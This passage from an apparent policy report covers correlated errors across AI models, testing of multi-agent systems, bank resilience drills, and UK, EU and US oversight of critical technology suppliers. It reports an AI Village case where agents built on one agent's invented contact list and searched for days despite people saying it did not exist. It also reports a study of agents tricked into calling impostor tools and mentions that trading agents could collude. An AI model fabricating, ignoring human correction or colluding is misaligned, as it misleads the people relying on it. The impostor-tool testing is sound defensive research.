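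They then gave the 38 models questions from ten unrelated benchmarks, asking each question five times. For each of the 703 possible pairs, they took the cases in which at least one model was wrong and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They rescaled this share so that 0 is the rate expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and about half that, 0.086, for those that wrote most differently.

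The pairs whose answers were closest in meaning scored almost the same (0.141) as those whose answers were furthest apart (0.139). A customer who picked a second model because its answers seemed different in meaning would therefore have gained nothing on this measure.

Tieman and Markou partly avoid the objection about baselines. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match, so a tempting wrong option does not count as a shared failure. But their formula uses each model's overall error rate, which does not account for questions that most models miss. Some of the remaining excess could therefore come from difficulty.

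The effect is also modest. With accuracy and meaning held fixed, the rank correlation between writing differently and failing together was −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the rankings. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, so the effect is probably real. The pairs that wrote most differently still failed together more often than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

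### Who can test a system of agents?

In all these studies, the models answered questions separately and never exchanged anything, so the data cannot show interaction failures. Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute divide systems of interacting agents into three tiers, according to the minimum set of rules that binds every agent.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls all the agents. Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring their own agents into a shared setting and agree on common rules. In an *open environment*, agents interact on the public internet and no authority governs them all.

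| Tier | Example | Who can act | Main obstacle to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | A company's help-desk agents pass requests to one another | The company | Some failures emerge only after many rounds of interaction |
| Federated | Buyers' and suppliers' agents trade in one marketplace | Each company for its own agents, and the marketplace or a joint agreement for what passes between them | No company can inspect the others' agents or run them in its own tests |
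| Open | A personal agent makes purchases from unfamiliar websites | Each company for its own agents, with standards bodies and governments needed for shared infrastructure | Nobody knows in advance which agents will meet |

The tiers depend on who runs the agents, regardless of whose models they use. A company that builds its own agents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is under singular governance and can test the whole combination. Two companies whose agents both run on Claude are in the federated tier, and neither can test the whole system alone. So for interaction failures, the number of organisations matters more than the number of AI providers.

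A company can also change tiers without noticing. It may have tested its customer-service agent with human customers, some of whom now send their own agents. Reid and colleagues warn that the company is then dealing with agents it does not control, even though it has changed nothing.

Even a company that controls every agent can't rely on testing them one by one. Reid and colleagues advise it to assemble the agents and their software as it plans to use them, and let them interact over many rounds in an isolated environment. The tester should start with a few agents that can do little and gradually add more. It should also deliberately cause faults, for example by removing an agent, delaying a reply or corrupting a message, and check whether they spread through the system. Each test needs repeating because the same starting point can lead to different results.

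Reid and colleagues propose that the federated tier's common rules require members to test their agents together in a shared environment. They also want investigators to be able to match entries across members' logs. Suppose a supplier ships 1,000 chairs and the buyer says it ordered 100. The buyer's log contains a message it sent, and the supplier's log contains an order it received. Without a common identifier, an investigator may not be able to tell whether these are the same message, or where the number changed. Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities for agents, a log that nobody can secretly alter, and records that each company signs electronically.

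Tests are least reliable in the open tier, where they can quickly go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test alongside a handful of others, and six months later competes with dozens for the same reservations. Its developer can test how well it withstands hostile agents, but can't test it with every agent it will meet. If a fault spreads between platforms, no single operator can stop it. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body could organise a common identity system for agents, but none has taken this on.

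Reid and colleagues use the three tiers to organise the problem and did not test them experimentally. They describe parts of the open tier as possibilities that nobody has yet observed at scale. Their account of who can act is more reliable, because it follows from who controls the agents, the logs and the rules.

### A false belief that spread between agents

Reid and colleagues also describe a failure among agents built on different companies' models. It happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents have their own computers and email accounts and share a group chat. In mid-2025, four of the agents, including ones based on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organising an event.

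The o3 agent referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts and asked the other agents to look it up. The Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with the list's name in the shared file system, and agents that found the file acted as if the list were real. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The Claude Opus agent tried to reconstruct the list from its own mailbox. Each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

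This was only partly an interaction failure, because o3's invention was its own fault, and a test of o3 alone might have revealed a tendency to make things up. But such a test would not have shown that an empty file could make the mistake persist for days. The mistake also spread even though the models came from different companies. Reid and colleagues still recommend mixing models because doing so may slow such errors, even if it doesn't reliably stop them.

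This is only one case, involving models from 2025. It is useful mainly because the organisers could see the shared chat and files and step in. If the four agents had belonged to four companies, each company might have seen only its own agent looking for a list that a partner had mentioned.

### Agents that call the wrong company's tool

Agents often use tools that other companies run, such as a service that fetches data. Many connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An agent chooses a tool partly by its name and description, but neither proves which company runs the tool.

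*When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) tested whether agents would call an impostor's tool instead of the legitimate one. Five models each had the harmless task of fetching a dataset and storing it, and could choose between the legitimate tool and a rival. The rival had twelve versions, which resembled the legitimate tool to varying degrees, and each model made 50 attempts with each version.

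In half of the twelve set-ups, no model called the wrong tool in more than 2% of its attempts. In the two most confusing ones, the results were very different:

| Model | Called the wrong tool | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96–100% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70–84% | 16–30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6–26% | 74–94% |

Half of the requests explicitly stressed the trusted destination or the intended tool supplier, but Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 still called the wrong tool every time. Their errors were perfectly consistent, so a test that measured only consistency across attempts would have given both models a perfect score.

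Claude's requests for clarification were safer than calling the wrong tool, but they did not solve the problem. An automated process may have nobody available to answer, and a person may not know which of two nearly identical tools to choose. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend that the software connecting agents to tools verify who runs each tool, for example by checking an electronic signature. Switching from GPT-5.4 to Qwen3.7 Max or DeepSeek V3 would not have protected a customer.

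The percentages measure how vulnerable agents are to a deliberate impostor in one simple task. They don't measure how often this happens in practice, or how often agents confuse two honest companies' tools. Testing an agent with only the legitimate tool would miss this failure, because it can occur only when the agent has a second tool to choose from.

Deliberate misuse spread over several AI services is also hard to spot, because providers who each see a part may not recognise the whole.

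### What the tests needed

The researchers who studied correlated errors didn't need inside access to any provider. Kim and colleagues mostly used answers that the leaderboards had already published, as did Jo and colleagues. Tieman and Markou reached all 38 of their models through APIs, 29 through one gateway, OpenRouter. A tester with enough money and a good set of questions could do the same without any special authority.

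Public interfaces are less useful for explaining why models share errors. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback, and similar model designs as possible reasons. To separate their effects, a researcher would need records that providers of proprietary models usually keep private, or would have to train models for the purpose.

Interaction tests are also much harder to scale. Tieman and Markou needed only 38 sets of answers to compare 703 pairs of models, because they could reuse each model's answers. To see how the same models interact as agents, a tester would have to run all 703 pairs separately, and testing groups of three would add 8,436 combinations. Different tools and instructions would multiply the number again. The tester would have to choose the combinations that matter most, and deployers know which ones they use.

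The tester also needs a shared environment and logs that cover every participant. Anbiaee and colleagues ran both tool servers and recorded which one responded, so they could identify the wrong calls even when the tools had identical names. When the agents and tools belong to separate companies, someone has to persuade or require each company to include its software in the same test and share its records.

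## What can firms that use AI find through their own resilience tests?

Banks and other firms that use AI rehearsed for supplier failures long before they used it. Much of the public evidence comes from UK finance because firms there must have plans for delivering important services even when a supplier fails, as the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* explains. A firm's tests can show how losing a model would affect its own customers. They are much less useful for finding out whether two providers share a data centre, or whether a backup could cope if everyone switched to it at once.

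### Mapping what a service depends on

A dependency map starts with something customers need, such as a refund for a disputed card payment, and works backwards. A bank lists the staff, software and suppliers involved at each step, then asks each supplier which other companies it relies on. For an AI assistant, the list might start with the software company that sells it, followed by the model, the cloud and the data centre.

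Suppose a bank buys its main assistant from one software company and a backup from another. If both run on Claude, the second contract gives no protection against an Anthropic outage. The bank can find this out by asking each seller which model its product uses.

The lower layers are harder to map, because the bank has a contract only with the software company, which may not know where the model runs. A map can also go out of date without any change at the bank. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members, mostly from financial and technology firms, complained that vendors often change their products at short notice. The map also needs to include systems that look unimportant. Oakes warned in *A systemic risk perspective on operational resilience* that seemingly innocuous back-office systems can have critical links to the rest of a firm.

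A 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, suggests that many firms mapping their providers would find the same few companies. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported, and the three largest providers of model APIs for 54%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that most of the detailed findings cover only the 105 of 196 respondents that completed the full survey. Still, with so few large providers, one firm's backup is often likely to be another firm's main provider.

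### How long can the firm cope?

Next, the bank decides how long customers can go without the service before they suffer serious harm. UK regulators call this limit an *impact tolerance*. It might be minutes for a fraud check and days for a tool that summarises complaints.

If the bank allows four hours for disputed payments, the Claude outage of 3 September 2026, which lasted just under three hours, would have fallen within the limit. OpenAI's seven-hour network incident in July would have exceeded it.

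The disruption can last longer than the outage, though, because work piles up. Say the desk receives 500 cases an hour, and 40 employees can each handle five an hour by hand, or 200 in total. The backlog grows by 300 an hour and reaches 1,200 after four hours. If the restored system and the staff can together process 700 cases an hour, they need another six hours to catch up, so the four-hour outage disrupts the service for ten hours.

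Firms can also limit the harm in ways other than handling cases by hand. In 2022 the Bank of England asked providers and users of a UK retail payment system to model a disruption that affected the accuracy of its data. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* lists as one of its main findings that firms should plan both to find another way to make the payments and to soften the effects of the disruption, for example by giving customers credit. A disputes desk could give temporary refunds for small amounts and investigate later.

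Many firms have not got this far. Sweden's financial regulator examined 50 firms and found shortcomings in their continuity, crisis and recovery plans, according to Realtid's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*.

### A drill, step by step

Suppose the bank now wants to find out whether its disputes desk can run on a second model. For each case, the assistant makes three tool calls: it looks up the payment, opens a file and issues a temporary refund. It then writes to the customer.

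Before the drill, the bank runs past cases with known correct outcomes through both models, with the refund tool disconnected. On the day, it brings in extra staff and blocks the main model at the gateway, so that requests go to the backup. Afterwards it switches back and checks that no customer received two refunds because one model had started a case and the other repeated it. The results might look like this:

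| Measure | Main model | Backup model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that received a response | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Tool calls that worked | 99.5% | 95% |
| Cases completed without staff | 98.5% | 86% |
| Completed cases with the wrong decision | 3% | 6% |
| Model cost per case | 4p | 6p |

A dashboard that showed only the top row would show a perfect switch. But a case needs all three tool calls to work, and if faults are independent, all three work in only 86% of cases with the backup (0.95³). Staff would have to handle about 71 cases an hour instead of seven or eight, which takes about 14 people instead of one or two. The bank has 40 employees available in the daytime but only five at night, so it would fail this drill at night.

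The backup model's higher price hardly matters here because it adds £10 an hour, while the extra staff would cost about £250 at £20 an hour each.

The rise in wrong decisions is the easiest problem to miss. If staff checked 100 cases from each model, they would expect to find about three mistakes from one and six from the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need about 750 cases from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few banks could check that many by hand during a drill, so they need the past cases with known outcomes.

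The drill should also include customers halfway through a conversation. As *ContinuityBench* showed, the backup may not receive their earlier messages, so they might have to explain their dispute again.

### Why the same prompts can behave differently

Engineers adjust their prompts over months to correct one model's tendencies, and those corrections may not suit another model. In *The Provider Failover That Multiplied Your Incident Surface*, Pan describes a switch to a backup model after which 12% of responses contain malformed JSON, a text format that other software has to read. The backup also refuses requests that the main model accepted, and responds so slowly that other programs time out. Pan's figures are illustrative, but the problems are plausible.

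There are few measurements of real switches between models. The closest evidence is probably the impostor-tool test by Anbiaee and colleagues. In its most confusing set-ups, Claude Sonnet 5 usually stopped to ask, while GPT-5.4 almost always called the wrong tool. Under those conditions, a bank that switched from Claude to GPT-5.4 would have had many more wrong tool calls. A switch in the other direction could have left an overnight process waiting until morning for an answer.

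However, all the models did well in the easiest set-ups. A firm that tested only easy cases could therefore miss large differences in how models behave on hard ones.

Pan recommends running the full set of tests on both models whenever a prompt changes. A firm can also copy a small share of real requests to the backup and compare its answers without showing them to customers. The comparison catches problems that a yearly drill would miss, but the firm has to share customer data with a second company and make sure the copied requests can't trigger real refunds.

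All this roughly doubles the work of maintaining prompts. Pan argues that a firm unwilling to do that work may be better off with one provider and a clear error message. That seems right for work that can wait, because a customer can try again after an error message but may act on a wrong answer. This approach is much less helpful for a service that has to be back within four hours.

### Leaving a provider for good

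An exit plan covers a permanent move to another provider, for example because the current one has closed, raised its prices or lost permission to serve the firm's country. The firm has to retrieve its data, rewrite and retest its prompts, reconnect its tools and agree a new contract, which could take months. It can test the plan by moving one small service completely and running it on the new provider for a few weeks.

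In the 2026 survey, firms rated many of their cloud suppliers as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested an exit plan, according to Lewis Silkin's account. The problem may get worse. A Bank of England expert panel expects firms to adopt AI faster than AI providers become replaceable, according to a summary of a Börsen-Zeitung article in HeadTopics' *Bank of England*.

### What firms told regulators

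On 2 September 2026, the day before the outages at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the FCA published a review of how financial firms were preparing for advanced AI models that can find security flaws. Firms reported that using these models had exposed weaknesses in their dependency mapping. Some were also asking suppliers how they checked the flaws that AI found and whether they could fix them quickly.

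The review does not discuss what firms would do if their main model failed. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), a companion article published the same day, comes closer by describing a software layer that can send tasks to several models and reduce early dependence on any one of them. A firm might use one tool to find security flaws and another to check the results.

The article is about cyber defence, though, and is explicitly not guidance. It also gives no evidence of how such a layer performs in an outage. The gateway faults that Pandey and Singh describe suggest that the layer could become a new single point of failure.

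### Exercises for a whole sector

Firms can rehearse together as well as separately. The UK's Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together financial firms and authorities, completed a simulation called SIMEX 26 on 8 October 2026. In the exercise, firms and authorities responded to a global disruption to cloud-based services, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). It included a live meeting of the committee that directs the sector's collective response to major incidents.

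The Bank of England expects firms to act on the results. The law firm's summary does not include the number of participants or any specific lessons, and it does not mention AI services. AI services may still have come up, since a global cloud failure would probably take down many of them.

The Bank of England plans to publish findings from a stress test with a matching scenario in summer 2027, which may provide more detail. The Bank invites the most important financial firms to take part in these tests in rotation, but participation is voluntary. Companies outside financial regulation can join as observers and advisers, so a cloud or AI provider could take part in one of those roles.

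Resilience exercises are good at revealing confusion about who should call whom, but many can't measure a real supplier's limits. According to Protiviti, a consultancy, more than 170 financial institutions took part in Quantum Dawn VII, an exercise run by a US securities industry association. The supplier that failed was fictional, so the organisers could only assume its spare capacity, not measure it.

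Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure took part in an exercise in Singapore in November 2024 alongside eight Asia-Pacific central banks, according to Fintech News Singapore. This was a more promising set of participants, because real suppliers can at least correct overly optimistic assumptions in a plan about what they can do.

Outside finance, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran a national exercise in April 2024 with over 2,200 participants. According to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX*, the exercise simulated an attack on cloud resources and examined how organisations respond when they share responsibility for security with a cloud company. That is useful practice for a deployer under attack, but replacing a healthy model with another that has too little capacity is a different problem.

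Planners have so far paid more attention to attacks that use AI than to failures of the AI services firms rely on. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says the Bank is working to include AI scenarios in its tests. By then, the UK group's AI taskforce had published two scenarios, both involving attackers using AI.

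The G7 finance ministers agreed in October 2026 to hold exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks. One possible scenario is an attack on AI infrastructure, according to LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026). That would come closer to a joint failure of AI providers, but the exercises are mainly meant to test the authorities' own crisis plans. Private firms may take part in some scenarios, according to Realtid.

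### Why every drill can pass and the real switch can fail

Suppose 20 banks use provider A and keep provider B as a backup. Each would send B an extra 500 requests a minute, and B has room for 3,000 more. The banks run their drills on different days, and B handles each one easily. When A actually fails, all 20 switch at once and send 10,000 requests a minute, more than three times what B can handle.

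All the banks can switch successfully only if

number of banks switching × extra demand from each ≤ B's spare capacity

A separate drill tests only whether B has room for one bank's requests. Here B has room for up to six banks, but not for seven or more. Banks also sensibly schedule drills for quiet periods, when B has the most room. If B had space for only 1,000 extra requests on a busy morning, it could take on just two banks. Automatic retries would then add to the load.

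A bank could pay B to reserve capacity. That would help if B kept it free, but the bank could not easily check whether B had promised the same computers to other customers. Without reservations, B may not see the danger either, because a bank that sends only a few test requests looks like a small customer.

Staff can run short in the same way. In November 2025, 38 clearing houses, which guarantee trades between financial firms, held a joint drill simulating the failure of a hypothetical member they all shared, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). FIN.'s *BoE publishes 2025 CCP Global Default Simulation findings* reports that they managed to carry out their procedures simultaneously, but several often needed the same specialists at once. A clearing house that ran the drill alone could have had those specialists to itself. Banks that plan to hire temporary staff from the same agency during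 an AI outage could face the same shortage.

Eurasia Review's *When One Technology Provider Fails, How Many Banks Can Still Pay?* raises the related concern that each bank's plan may implicitly assume the supplier will restore that bank's service first. The article proposes a joint exercise that uses artificial transactions and counts how many legitimate payments the banks can complete after one hour and after one business day, without skipping required checks. A version for AI could count correctly decided cases across all participating firms, which would reveal both capacity shortages and declines in quality.

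Joint tests could also reveal mistakes that no single bank would recognise as part of a pattern. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members observed that correlated errors may spread gradually and become visible only when firms compare results.

Deployers could organise much of this themselves. Ten firms accounted for 62% of the most important AI systems reported in the 2026 survey, so the switching plans of a few large firms might cover much of the demand. A neutral body could add up the plans without showing any firm its competitors' figures. It would still need to know B's spare capacity and whether B shares a data centre with A. The banks have no right to either fact unless their contracts with B provide for it.

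## What can sector regulators compel?

A bank has to rely on its contract to learn about a backup provider's spare capacity or data centres, but a regulator can sometimes require the provider to disclose this information. Financial regulators have the most developed powers of this kind. In the UK, they can demand information and tests directly from a technology supplier once the Treasury has designated it a critical third party. By December 2026 the Treasury had designated nine companies, none of them mainly a developer of AI models.

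### How the Treasury designates a supplier

The Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) jointly oversee critical third parties. The PRA is the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties, usually on the regulators' recommendation, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

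The legal test is whether a failure in the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. Being widely used is not enough. For example, every bank in London could use the same app to book meeting rooms, and its failure still wouldn't threaten the system. The whole process of choosing critical third parties takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.

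The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. These five provide the financial sector with more specialised services, such as BlackRock's investment-management platform Aladdin and Form3's payment technology.

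The regulators oversee only the services of a designated company that the financial system depends on, and the Treasury expects the number of designated companies to stay small.

### What the regulators can demand

Regulators can require a designated company to test how it would cope with disruption, assess its own resilience and report incidents in stages, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026). They can also order a *skilled-person review*, in which an independent expert examines the company and reports to the regulators.

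A cloud company's test might start with the loss of all its data centres in one region. The company works out which financial services would stop, how quickly it could move them elsewhere, and whether that is fast enough. The result depends heavily on what the company assumes about its own suppliers, so the rules also require it to map the people, technology and outside companies behind each service.

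Such a map could have helped before OpenAI's seven-hour network incident in July, when a supplier's automatic defences caused a second wave of disruption. OpenAI is not a designated company, but a designated cloud company could depend on a network contractor in the same way.

Incident reports could also provide the detailed accounts of outages that AI companies rarely publish. A designated company must report serious incidents to the regulators and to the financial firms affected. Regulators can then compare reports from several companies and look for a common cause.

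Form3 shows why it helps to oversee several suppliers at once. It runs its payment service on several clouds so that payments can continue if one fails, but this works only if the clouds fail separately. If Form3's cloud providers are among the four that the Treasury has designated, the regulators can question both Form3 and the providers. They can then check whether two of the providers rely on the same building or network contractor, which Form3 might not be able to find out itself.

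The published duties mostly apply to one company at a time, so separate tests could miss that two cloud companies both plan to call in the same contractor after a power failure. The regulators could find the overlap by comparing the plans or by giving both companies the same scenario on the same day. The official announcements don't mention any such joint test.

Forcing a repair is harder than getting information. The regulators can make rules for designated companies, give them directions and publicly criticise them. In serious cases they can restrict the services a company provides to financial firms, but they can't fine it under this regime. A ban on a major cloud company would be hard to use because it could cause the disruption the regime exists to prevent.

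The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of the work, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

### Are AI models covered?

Google and Microsoft develop AI models, but the Treasury designated their cloud businesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not on the list.

The cloud companies also sell access to AI models, including those of other companies. A bank can buy access to Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, for example. It is unclear whether the regulators oversee services like Bedrock. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* limits oversight to "systemic services" but does not list them. Basic computing and storage almost certainly count, because banks run core systems on them. A model-hosting service would count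 if its failure could threaten the financial system, and whether it could depends on what banks use the models for.

When the outages of 3 September 2026 occurred, the regime had been in force for seven weeks, but the Treasury had not designated any of the companies that had problems that day. The regulators could ask banks how they had coped, but they could not use the regime to make SpaceX explain what had broken in Memphis or which customers the failure had affected.

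There is a reasonable case for designating the largest model developers. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the Bank and FCA's 2026 survey considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. Different firms answered the two surveys, so the comparison is rough. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of these outside systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A regulator with direct access could check what suppliers had told firms.

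The argument against this is that an important tool at one bank is not necessarily critical to the whole system. Only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy, and in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the system as a whole, considered the use of agents in systemically important work still limited, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported. If a bank uses a model to draft emails and can manage without it for a day, an outage is unlikely to threaten financial stability.

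Regulators can therefore start collecting the evidence now, even if it may be too early to designate a model developer. Dependence on AI could grow considerably during a six-month designation process. Forty percent of respondents rated critical dependencies on outside suppliers a high or severe concern, rising to 63% when they looked one to three years ahead. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also raised the question of how much resilience to expect from important technology suppliers that fall below the threshold for designation.

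### The argument over delay

The Financial Policy Committee has monitored the risk from shared suppliers since 2017. In 2021 it concluded that risks to financial stability could increase without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament created the oversight powers in 2023. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, and the first designations came 18 months later.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, said it was unclear why the Treasury had been "so slow to use the new powers". It called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, and wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests.

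Breeden replied on 1 April and rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach to AI as "wait and see". She wrote that preparations for the first designations were advancing and that Treasury officials were gathering the necessary evidence. She also confirmed that an AI provider could be designated if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability.

The committee was right that the Treasury moved too slowly. If the process takes six months, the Treasury could have made its first designations by the middle of 2025. Some caution was still sensible, because each designation brings new duties for the company and more work for the regulators. The July designations largely met the committee's demand on cloud providers, but the Treasury had not designated any specialist AI company by early December.

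Sector regulators seem unlikely to get more powers over AI soon. According to Legal 500, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the committee in October that the FCA was not yet asking for any.

### Agents that trade alike

Designation mainly addresses outages, but AI can also disrupt financial markets while every system is running. If many investment firms use agents that read the same news and reach the same conclusion, the agents may all sell at once. The Financial Policy Committee warned in November that such effects could arise even if each agent works as intended, according to Business Quarter. Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, has also warned that trading agents could collude, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

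Economists call it *herding* when investors move together in this way. Suppose 100 funds each have a 30% chance of selling £10 million of shares after some bad news, and every £100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. If the funds decide independently, about 30 will sell and the price will fall by about 3%. The number of sellers will usually be between 21 and 39, so the price will rarely fall by much more than 4%.

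Now suppose all 100 funds use the same agent, which makes the same decision for each of them. There is a 70% chance that nobody sells and a 30% chance that everybody does, in which case the price falls by 10%. The average fall is still 3%, and a test of any one fund would still show a 30% chance of selling.

Even a weak tendency to act alike matters when there are many funds. With n funds, each with a probability p of selling, and a correlation ρ between any two funds' decisions,

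variance in the number of sellers = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how much the number of sellers typically differs from its average. For 100 independent funds, it is 4.6. A correlation of only 0.1 between the funds raises it to about 15, making the swings in price more than three times as large.

This formula covers a single round of decisions. In a real market, agents may see the first fall in price and sell more. A simulation can include this feedback. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated stock market in which language models trade with different strategies, information and starting wealth. Each agent submits orders in a standard format and explains its reasoning in ordinary language. The software matches buyers with sellers, and the process repeats.

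A researcher could study herding in such a market by running it first with every agent on the same model, then with several different models. The agents' instructions also matter, because Lopez-Lira found that the models followed their assigned strategies consistently. Two agents built on the same model might trade in opposite directions if one was told to buy cheap shares and the other to follow trends. A regulator that counted only how many firms used each model could therefore misjudge the risk of herding.

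Agents may also make the same decision for a good reason. If a company announces that it is bankrupt, sensible investors will all sell its shares, whatever software they use. A researcher therefore needs something to compare the agents with. Project Logos, a collaboration between the Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, will compare portfolio managers based on language models with managers that follow fixed rules. It will also look for conditions that make correlated decisions more or less likely, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026).

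Breeden's April letter describes simulation work of this kind and suggests it could explore ways to reduce herding, such as changing the goals that firms give their agents. The July report adds that Bank staff are studying agents in payments and trading. It also repeats an earlier commitment to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests, and says these will probably need to give more weight to disruption that hits many firms or their technology suppliers at once.

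So far, the Bank has published more about its plans than its results. The BIS page on Project Logos, last updated in June, gives no findings, and in late November Business Quarter described the Bank's work on the project as ongoing. A planned proof-of-concept report should include observations of the agents' behavior, according to BIS's *Project Logos* summary.

A simulation with invented agents can show that herding is possible, but not how likely it is in the real market. To estimate that, researchers would need to know which models firms use, what instructions they give them and how much money the agents control. Firms normally keep this secret, but financial regulators can demand it from the firms they supervise. This gives the Bank and the FCA a large advantage over outside researchers, provided they use this information to set up the simulation.

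Collecting this information is not yet urgent for fully autonomous trading. The July report found that trading firms were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding help, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. But now is a good time to collect it, because firms could still change how they use agents before much money depends on them.

### The EU's longer list

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets European regulators designate critical technology suppliers without waiting for a finance ministry. They have named 19, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and the telecoms company Orange, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*.

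The list also includes the data-centre companies Equinix and Digital Realty. This is useful because two AI or cloud providers may share a building without knowing it, but the landlord knows who its tenants are. None of the 19 companies listed is mainly an AI model developer, although the EU AI Act regulates developers separately.

DORA also helps regulators find shared suppliers by requiring every financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts that includes important subcontractors for its critical services. A bank's register might show, for example, that its main AI supplier and its backup both use the same data-centre company. A regulator could notice this without testing either model, and could then search other banks' registers for the same overlap. The search would miss any subcontractor that the AI supplier had not told the bank about.

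European regulators can demand documents from a designated supplier, inspect its premises and recommend changes. If it refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for every day of delay, for up to six months. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion could owe up to €1 million a day.

The fines don't apply if a supplier declines to follow a recommendation. The supplier has to explain why, and the regulators can make its refusal public. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the service. Like a UK ban, that would be hard to do quickly if the banks had no good alternative.

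Regulators may also struggle to inspect providers outside Europe. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited, even though the Dora list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries. An inspection outside the EU requires the company's consent, and the local authorities must not object. This would matter if European banks relied on a model that ran in a data centre in Memphis. UK and EU regulators have agreed to share information about the suppliers they both oversee, but neither can force an inspection of an American data centre.

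#### Attacking a shared supplier on purpose

Some EU financial firms must also undergo a *threat-led penetration test* at least every three years. Specialists study the criminals or hostile states that might attack the firm, then imitate their methods against its live systems. Only a few people at the firm know about the test, so it also shows whether the rest of the staff notice the attack.

If the firm relies on an outside supplier, the test may need to include that supplier. When a cloud company serves hundreds of banks, a separate simulated attack for each bank could disrupt its other customers. DORA therefore allows a *pooled test*, in which the supplier hires an external tester, one bank directs the work, and several banks take part.

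A pooled test could reveal that one stolen password at an AI supplier would expose conversations from five banks. Five separate tests would miss this if each stopped at the edge of the bank's own systems. The pooled test would also spare the supplier from explaining the same weakness five times.

These tests are meant to find ways an attacker could get in. They are much less suited to finding out whether two providers share a cooling system or whether a backup has enough capacity. The testers work on live systems, so they can't shut down a supplier's data centre. A pooled test also covers one supplier shared by many firms, while many cross-provider failures involve several suppliers used by one firm. Regulators would have to coordinate tests at two or more suppliers to study these failures.

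### What US regulators can reach

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, US banking regulators can examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. They don't need to designate the company first. The Act could cover the services of a cloud company that runs a bank's core systems. Whether it applied to an AI model would depend on what the model did for the bank.

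The power is broad, but it doesn't cover the whole financial sector. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees brokers and investment funds, has no general power to examine their technology suppliers, and the regulator of credit unions lost a similar power in 2001. Still, US regulators have an advantage over UK and EU regulators because most of the largest AI providers and many of their data centres are in the US.

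### Would a hospital's regulator have the same powers?

Suppose a bank, an electricity company, a telecoms company and a hospital in England all use the same AI supplier, and it fails for a day. Their regulators can all ask their own sector's organisations what went wrong, but they have very different powers over the supplier:

| Customer | What the authorities can require of the customer | Can the sector's regulator make the AI supplier run a resilience test? |
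|---|---|---|
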